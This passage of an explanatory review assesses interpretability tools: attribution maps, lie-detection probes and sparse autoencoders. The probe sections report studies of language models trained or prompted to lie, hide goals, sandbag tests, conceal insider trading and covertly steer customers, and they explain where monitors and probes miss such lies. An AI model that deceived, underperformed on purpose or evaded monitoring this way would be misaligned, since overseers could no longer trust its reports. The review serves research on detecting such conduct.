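| Dogs: network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
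| Dogs: normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photos, a normal network's gradient map looked slightly more like evidence of the fault than a faulty network's did. Guided backpropagation, which failed the sanity checks, was the best at marking known tags but was also prone to false alarms.

The evidence about clean images is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern scores were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is about weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the faulty network's maps did look different from a normal network's. However, an engineer checking one network has no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't suspect a hospital tag that isn't in the image from a difference somewhere on a hand.

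This measure also assumes that every image the engineer inspects is clean. An engineer who looks at 20 random X-rays has only about a 1% chance of seeing no tag if one in five carries it, but an 82% chance if one in a hundred does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a patch planted in some training images. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified test image couldn't reveal the patch because it wasn't in that image, so finding it required tracing the error back to the training images.

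Debugging usually means looking for a fault nobody has thought of. Someone who already suspects the tag can test for it directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which networks were faulty. For a visible fault that somebody suspects, a direct test is easier to interpret than the map and gives fewer false alarms. The map would be most valuable for finding unsuspected faults, but this study found it least reliable for those.

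### What maps add for the people who use them

The 2022 study also asked 200 people to rate models for deployment, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. They gave participants SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions.

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, and people with maps gave it 3. The difference was statistically significant, so the maps helped somewhat, but a 3 is not a rejection. With a warning, the medians were the same, but the difference was not significant. The only group to reject the faulty model, with a median of 2, had a warning and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user has chosen. To test for a hospital tag with TCAV, someone has to think of hospital tags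 and collect examples of them.

This is the earliest of these debugging studies to test maps against a simple alternative, since it included a group with no explanations. It came 12 years after the first gradient explanations and six years after Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME for deciding which models to trust.

A year earlier, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had compared aids for a related task, spotting individual wrong predictions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), they asked 320 members of the public whether a network's labels for photos were correct. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, some three similar training images, and some a heatmap from a separate program that marks the main object in a photo without using the classifier.

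On photos of everyday objects, an automatic rule that accepted confident predictions was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. This is one of the better results for attribution maps. But one heatmap that ignored the classifier helped about as much, so people may have benefited from being shown where the object was, rather than from learning about the network. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, people who saw the confidence score did worse than the automatic rule, with or without a heatmap.

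Machine-learning experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with such experience two networks that were meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and lorries instead. For each of a series of photos, participants chose which network was more likely to be right. They chose correctly 67.8% of the time without maps. With SmoothGrad maps, people who saw them only while learning about the networks chose correctly 80.0% of the time, and people who also had them while answering did so 48.9% of the time. Neither difference was significant by the study's test, and the groups were small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit.

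Im and colleagues also made artificial "oracle" maps that followed simple rules and made the answers nearly obvious. Even these didn't significantly improve people's choices. They did help people describe the fault: 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned how the faulty network treated cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real maps. On another task, predicting the effect of blurring part of a photo, people with real maps were much less likely than people without maps to notice that blurring hardly ever changed the network's answer for photos with no bus or train. The maps may have drawn their attention to details and away from this simple pattern.

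### The watermark, tested again

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported another influential success. A classifier that told horses from cars had learned to use a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on horse pictures, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted it. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can reveal what a model has learned.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps look different when a model has not learned to use a watermark. They trained separate networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photos. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79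 on photos where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

Then they made maps of the same test photos with five methods, including LRP with the settings from 2019. When the watermark was present, its pixels received about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. Their importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the photo accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether it had been a useful or useless clue in training accounted for only 2 to 3%.

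An edge detector gave similar pictures, as it had in 2018, but edges only partly explained the maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness code, so that darker pixels had higher numbers, the networks performed just as well. Yet some methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. Those maps depended on an arbitrary choice of how to encode brightness as numbers.

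If the hospital's maps behave the same way, they will be bright over the letters PORT on every portable scan, whether or not the network uses the letters. The 2019 map correctly indicated that the classifier used the watermark, but it would probably have looked much the same if the classifier hadn't used it.

Clark and colleagues tested one common type of network and did not test LIME or the two methods that had passed the sanity checks, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. They also ignored whether attribution values were positive or negative, although in 2018 these signs had carried much of the information about the model in methods that multiply by the image. Some methods may therefore do better. But the result also raises a question about the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs. Its similarity scores covered only the network with the planted fault, and a sound network's maps might also have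 highlighted the bamboo forest because it is full of sharp edges.

Researchers have recently tried to make auditing with maps more systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that most analyses still examine maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Its method ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset, then compares the ranking for the model under test with those for a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. The model trained on balanced data serves as the normal model that an engineer usually lacks, but someone must first suspect the attribute. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) labels the parts of each image and summarises how important each kind of part is to the model. In its tests, this method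 exposed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, which a person checking a few maps would probably miss.

Combining many maps doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If a method highlights every watermark, watermarks will appear consistently in the summary even if the model ignores them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to find recurring regions, then masks those regions or suppresses the corresponding features to see whether the model's performance changes. The maps are used only to choose where to intervene, and the intervention can show that a choice was wrong. An obvious baseline is to mask every region in turn without computing maps, which takes more computation but can't inherit their bias.

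## Do probes detect lies outside the data they were trained on?

Researchers could test attribution maps by planting a watermark in some photos and checking whether a network had learned to use it. Lies are harder to plant. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, so anyone testing a lie detector needs to know what a model believes as well as what it writes. (Google's probes for Gemini don't have this problem, because people can read a request for help with a cyberattack and label it.)

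### How a linear probe works

In Llama 3.3 70B, each layer's activations for one token form a list of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe takes one list, *h*, or the average of the lists for a whole reply, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the results:

*s*(*h*) = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, with *y* = 1 for false ones and *y* = 0 for true ones. They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

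−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

This total is small when false statements get probabilities near 1 and true ones get probabilities near 0. The language model itself doesn't change.

A simpler method sets the weights to the average activation for false statements minus the average for true ones. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, false statements average (3, 2) and true ones (1, 3), so the weights are (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages scores 1.5, which can be the cut-off. The probe then labels a new activation of (2.5, 2) false because it scores 3, and one of (1, 2.5) true because it scores −0.5.

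A probe has thousands of weights, but researchers often train it on only a few hundred statements. Many different sets of weights will then fit the training data perfectly but classify other statements differently. Some may detect truth, and others only something that correlated with truth in the training data.

### From false statements to lies

In 2022, Burns and colleagues showed that a probe could find true answers without any labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they turned each yes-or-no question into a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trained a probe to minimise

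(*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1)² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

Here *p* is the probability the probe gives that a statement is true. The first term is small when the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues called this an initial step towards discovering what a model knows, as distinct from what it says.

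Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on the activations of language models reading statements labeled true or false, on subjects such as cities and chemical elements. When tested on a subject left out of training, the network was right 71 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Azaria and Mitchell suggested using it to make AI-written text more reliable. Their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, claims more than the result shows, because in the main experiments the models were reading sentences the researchers had supplied, not telling lies.

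Levinstein and Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, first posted in 2023. Their simplest test was to negate statements from the probes' training data, and Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified the negated versions. A probe that had learned to recognise names that often appear together, for example, would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" as true but would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

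Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a conceptual objection that better training data would not remove. Properties other than truth can fit the labels or behave consistently under negation. Whether most people would accept a statement does both, at least for ordinary facts. A probe that learned this property could pass every test that uses ordinary facts, so its accuracy would not show whether it had found the model's beliefs.

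*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) illustrates a similar problem with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can learn either one and get a perfect score. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the expected answer will rank the cases backwards, giving an AUROC near 0 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance. Researchers can rule out this mistake by adding labelled conversations with rivals to the training data, but many other sets of probe weights will still fit that data.

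### A probe for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception rather than false statements. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same simple facts twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discarded the activations for the last few tokens of each fact, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the end of the sentence. The probe could therefore learn only which instruction the model had received, not whether the sentence was true.

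Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on quite different material, including cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. They considered this promising for future monitoring, but not yet good enough for a robust defence against deception.

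Arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a model writes a million responses, and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 95% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 lies and about 10,000 honest responses, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. The 1% rate was also measured on ordinary chat, and honest answers in situations that tempt a model to lie might set off the probe more often.

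One of the detection figures was also too high. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each response. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a cut-off.

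Researchers started comparing deception probes with simpler methods much sooner than they had for attribution maps. The probes were first demonstrated in 2022 and first proposed as a practical tool in 2023. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues tested whether a deception probe helped a language model that was already reading the conversation, and found a small but encouraging gain. In the same year, Nardo and colleagues listed 18 applications of deception probes.

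### Lies of other kinds

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to see whether lie detectors work on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. In some datasets, the models were instructed to lie, while in others they avoided answering a harmful question truthfully or had been trained to keep a secret. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing is pushing it to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which reuses the data, explains that for multiple-choice questions with a harmful context, a reply is a lie if the chosen letter differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions.

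The benchmark's main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, probes trained in the Apollo style scored near 0.5 on most datasets. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall, though it couldn't detect lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On those lies, the benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

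In a later study of these false denials, *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on a layer halfway through Llama, and its AUROC rose to 0.94. At the usual cut-off, it still flagged none of the 139 lies. The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies in this dataset deny knowledge and most of the honest replies don't, so sorting replies by whether they contain a denial gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations.

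Al Zami and colleagues removed that clue by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.78. Some random sets of weights did nearly as well, with 2.5% of them scoring above 0.73. The researchers also built a detector from questions that Llama could answer and questions that nobody could, following every question with the same scripted denial. This detector scored 0.79 on the identical replies. The method worked better on a Mistral model, barely beat random weights on a Qwen model, and failed on a small sample from a Gemma model. Activations seem to contain some information about whether a denial is false, but the replies answered different questions, so the detectors may have picked up the topic.

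Al Zami and colleagues also set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of the honest answers in the dataset under test. None of the six simple linear detectors they compared this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models. A more complicated detector might do better.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that detectors trained on some kinds of lie did not generalize to others. The researchers got models to lie in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. Some models denied abilities they had shown elsewhere, and others invented reasons for an answer they had chosen because of a star next to it. The detectors were language models trained to answer "did you lie?", which made them far more flexible than a linear probe. The researchers trained them on half the kinds of lie and tested them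 on the rest.

The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without the extra training, and combining more datasets didn't help. A detector trained on lies about being unable to draw pictures with text characters worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training.

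Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned what each setting looked like. A detector can do well on flattering replies, for example, by detecting agreement with the user. They also doubted their labels. When GPT-5 checked each candidate lie against the full record, about a quarter of the labels changed. If many of the remaining "lies" weren't lies, that could explain why a detector failed to find what they had in common.

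### Whether the test models were lying

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) why it is hard to tell whether a model is lying. A model might produce a false sentence without planning to deceive, much as a stick insect gives birds a false belief without planning anything. A model playing a company spokesperson may be describing what its character would say. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a contradiction between two conversations doesn't prove that either contained a lie.

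Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence by reflex. If it isn't lying, a detector that doesn't flag the sentence is right, but the test counts this as a missed lie. A detector that flags the sentence is scored as correct, though it may have detected only a side effect of the training. Both good and bad results are therefore hard to interpret when nobody has checked what the model believes.

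Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. AuditBench, for instance, checked that each model showed its hidden behaviour but not whether the model knew about it. The write-up for another set says its models probably didn't think of themselves as deliberately underperforming.

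Many of these test models started from Llama 3.3 70B, which often gives unreliable answers about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, it falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on no more than 2.5%. Labels in one part of Liars' Bench were also doubtful. An AI checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the samples marked as lies, compared with 13% marked as honest. If the supposedly correct answer was wrong, a model marked as lying may have answered correctly.

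So the institute built 13 test models of its own. It took two Qwen models that write out their reasoning and told them to adopt one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or doing badly at maths in English. It also told them to mention the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. It then removed the instructions from the resulting transcripts and trained the models on them, so that the behaviour no longer depended on a prompt.

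One pair of behaviours involved a secret belief that the user was male or female. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, a model with the female version reasoned that the user was a woman and chose the feminine "allée". Asked directly, it denied having any idea of the user's gender. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they tested whether it also affected unfamiliar tasks. The versions built on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, and those on the older one in 60%. (A perfect score wasn't possible, since many tasks could be answered without considering gender.)

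Cooney and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe and a new probe called Did-You-Lie. Did-You-Lie reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, and its training examples included that question. They also tested an older detector that looks for an unusual pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They trained each detector separately for each model. The table gives median results for the 13 test models and, for comparison, for models that were simply told or pressured to lie about trivia.

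| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still ranked the trained lies above honest answers fairly reliably, but the cut-off that the researchers had set on ordinary chat was almost useless for detecting them. A better cut-off would recover some of the lost performance, but to choose one, an auditor would need examples of the kind of lie they want to detect.

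The cause of the failure also differed between detectors. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make the model keep the gender secret, the Apollo-style probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did no better than guessing. These two evidently couldn't detect this kind of lie however it arose. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its drop.

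A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favored it because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Any attempt to verify a model's beliefs creates a similar bias. Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies that some method has already detected.

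For prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other methods in an audit.

### Matching the probe to the lie

If different kinds of lie leave different traces, researchers could train a separate probe for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept Apollo's method but replaced the instructions to be an honest or a deceptive person with instructions describing particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with various settings and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the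 choice of facts.

On ten deception datasets, the probe using the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The second gain is partly luck, because the researchers ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the best result. To see how much was luck, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe was again the best 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original on 12 of them.

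Specialised probes can also avoid false alarms. In one scenario, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate those examples, though some of it may have been about the setting and not about lying. Specialised probes could suit a company that knows which kind of deception it is worried about. Training one probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data is less promising. When Cooney and colleagues tried it, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84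 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

### An open contest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). Nine other teams had prepared the datasets, and the final ranking used average AUROC across held-out test sets. The main change was that the people building the detectors had not designed the test. In one track, competitors could read the conversations, question the suspect model and use a small language model as a judge. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's activations.

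A team from EleutherAI, a research group, led both tracks for most of the month. On the two datasets available during the contest, it finished with an average AUROC of 0.945 with access to activations and 0.926 without. The difference is weak evidence about probes, because both entries relied mainly on the judge, which answered each question itself and then checked the suspect's claims. The white-box entry also used the suspect model's assessment of its own transcript. It used a probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

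The organisers' own probes scored AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.71 on the harder of the two datasets. After the contest, the EleutherAI team tested five linear probes on a much broader collection of lies. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked lies significantly below honest answers on at least one.

However, judges that read only text had an unexpected advantage. The EleutherAI team collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The wording could not reveal which replies were lies, but three judge models still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to predict which questions Gemma could answer. This works for trivia because language models learn from much of the same text. It would not help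 with a goal that only one model had, so comparisons on factual lies may understate how useful probes are.

The winning white-box entry on the final test sets also relied on asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues later ran a plain Apollo-style probe on eight of the ten test sets. Its average AUROC was 0.78, which would have put it fifth among 30 published entries. That is a respectable result for a method that needs so little compute, but it is still far from what would be needed when lies are rare.

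### More data and larger probes

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report much better results. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them honest. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the final reply is false. For example, a model might misreport the result of a tool it has just used, or answer wrongly and then insist it was right. The labels don't depend on what a particular model believes, so researchers can use the same data for many models. The labels' estimated error rate was 0.74%.

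They also built larger probes. Their axial probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and every token in the last exchange. A medium-sized probe summarises how activations vary together across tokens. Both can use patterns that a linear probe at a single layer would miss.

In one test, models worked as agents on ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs their instructions also included a secret harmful task. The detectors had to identify the steps taken after the agent began the secret task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions. The advantage was clearer at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text-reading monitor did.

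The probes had an advantage over the text monitors because the secret instructions were in the agent's context and so could affect its activations, but the text monitors couldn't see them. Detecting the instructions alone would not have been enough, though, because harmless steps from earlier in the same runs counted as negative cases. Performance kept improving as training data was added, up to the full amount. Once there were 15,000 examples, including more kinds of lie without increasing the total made almost no difference on this test.

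Hollinsworth and colleagues then took seven of the AI Security Institute's test models, on which the earlier probes had failed, and changed several things at once.

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts, mostly written by other models |
| Activations used | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token in the last exchange |
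| Question asked before reading activations | Whether the model lied | None |
| Honest cases | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of goals that other test models had |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

A single-layer linear probe trained on the new data scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger design therefore accounts for about half of the improvement when compared with the best single layer, and all of it when compared with the worst. Nobody has separated the effects of the other changes.

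The 0.94 was also measured with the model's written reasoning still in its context. Hollinsworth and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so the probe may have benefited from activations that reflected that text. They also ran the test without the reasoning on eight test models, and asked each model afterwards whether it had responded truthfully. In that version, the axial probe's median was 0.91, and simple linear probes averaged over several layers reached 0.90.

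Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes" in answer to that question worked about as well, without training a probe. The median AUROC was again 0.91. At a cut-off of 2% false positives, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the comparison caught 39%. The share caught by the probe ranged from 5% to 94% across the test models.

Probes did better than this baseline on another test. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, so the test needed no planted lies. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98, while the comparison of "Yes" and "No" ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and was perfect on Kimi K3. However, the researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which excluded more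 than 80% of each model's answers.

The probes did worst on the model that underperformed at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone just asks about it. When they first showed it an example of its own bad maths, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But in the lies used in the original test, the model's reasoning had mentioned the goal, which the institute took as evidence that the model believed it had that goal. Either that evidence is weaker than it seemed or the probe missed real lies, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

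The results from a model trained for the study are easier to interpret. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about graphics chips towards an invented company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. It behaved normally when the instructions put the user on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false positives. Under the free plan, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, which seems correct, since the model wasn't promoting Bird Labs there. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would have had no warning from the probe about how the model treated business customers.

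## Do sparse autoencoders improve detection and control?

Most lie-detection probes are trained on labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for and collect enough examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, and people work out afterwards what each latent responds to. If the latents matched the concepts a model uses, an engineer could detect harmful requests by watching one latent and change the model's behaviour by turning another up or down.

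### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE's encoder takes the activations *x* for one token and gives each latent a strength:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

Here *f* is the list of strengths, and the SAE learns the weights *W* and the constants *b*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each latent is either off or positive. The decoder has a direction *d* for each latent, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. It multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results, plus a learned constant *c*, to get a reconstruction:

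*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active at once, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *c* is zero, and there are three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together reproduce *x* with strengths of 3 and 4, totalling 7. The third reproduces it alone with a strength of 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. The penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength; with λ = 0.2, the total is smallest at a strength of 4.9 rather than 5. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token.

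Training an SAE to use few latents can distort what they mean. An SAE might have one latent for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on a sentence about a dog, but the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by building "animal" into the dog latent's direction and leaving the animal latent off. Researchers call this feature absorption. A detector based on the animal latent would then miss the dogs, and the latent's label would not reveal the gap.

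To steer with latent *i*, researchers choose a new strength *s* for it and replace *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + (*s* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

Setting the third latent to 10 in the example gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). This leaves the rest of *x* alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. (The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built use a written description in place of latents.)

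### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2023, Bricken et al. at Anthropic and, independently, Cunningham et al. showed that the latents SAEs extract from small language models could be easier for people to understand than the models' neurons. Many papers followed, most of them aimed at improving reconstruction, training SAEs more efficiently or fixing their weaknesses.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found millions of latents. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and setting it to ten times its highest normal strength made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version of Claude online for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the change as a precise adjustment to the model's internal activations rather than an instruction to play a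 part. The steered model mentioned the bridge in answers to almost anything. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The researchers had labelled the latent by looking at text that activated it, and turning it up affected what Claude wrote in the way the label predicted. This was good evidence that the latent was related to the bridge in what Claude wrote as well as in what it read. A label that had fitted the examples only by luck would probably have failed this test.

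Golden Gate Claude was much weaker as a demonstration of control. An instruction can also make a chatbot bring up a bridge, and Anthropic did not compare the steered model with one instructed to do so. Anthropic also didn't measure side effects, though the pelican example suggests there were many. Engineers normally want to change one behaviour without affecting the others, and Golden Gate Claude did nearly the opposite. The latent was also set to ten times its highest normal strength, far outside the range the model ordinarily uses, so the result is weaker evidence of what the latent does at normal strengths.

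Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of the more serious latents they found, such as ones connected with deception, because a model can have a concept of lying without lying. But some later users saw SAEs as a step towards listing everything a model represents and checking the list for dangers. That plan works only if the list is nearly complete and the labels are right.

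Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did look at side effects later in 2024, in *Evaluating Feature Steering*. They steered latents related to social bias and found a range of strengths that changed the model's answers without much damage to its general abilities. Beyond that range, the model got worse and eventually became useless. Steering could also change biases other than the one named in the latent's label.

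The quality of the SAEs was also in doubt. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, even though the first undoes far more training. Neel Nanda replied that researchers just didn't know how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

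### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They picked the task partly because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A dense linear probe, which uses every number in a layer's activations, can learn coincidences in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents can learn fewer of these, so it should stay more accurate when the data changes.

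The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from different sources. Both sets included disguised harmful requests and requests that looked harmful but had been made innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The test set used kinds of disguise that did not appear in training.

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on requests like those in its training data and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. Probes that used one latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with more latents could. The team wrote in its summary that this took about 20 latents, though in its detailed results five were enough to close most of the gap. But the performance of these probes fell more than the dense probe's on the shifted requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

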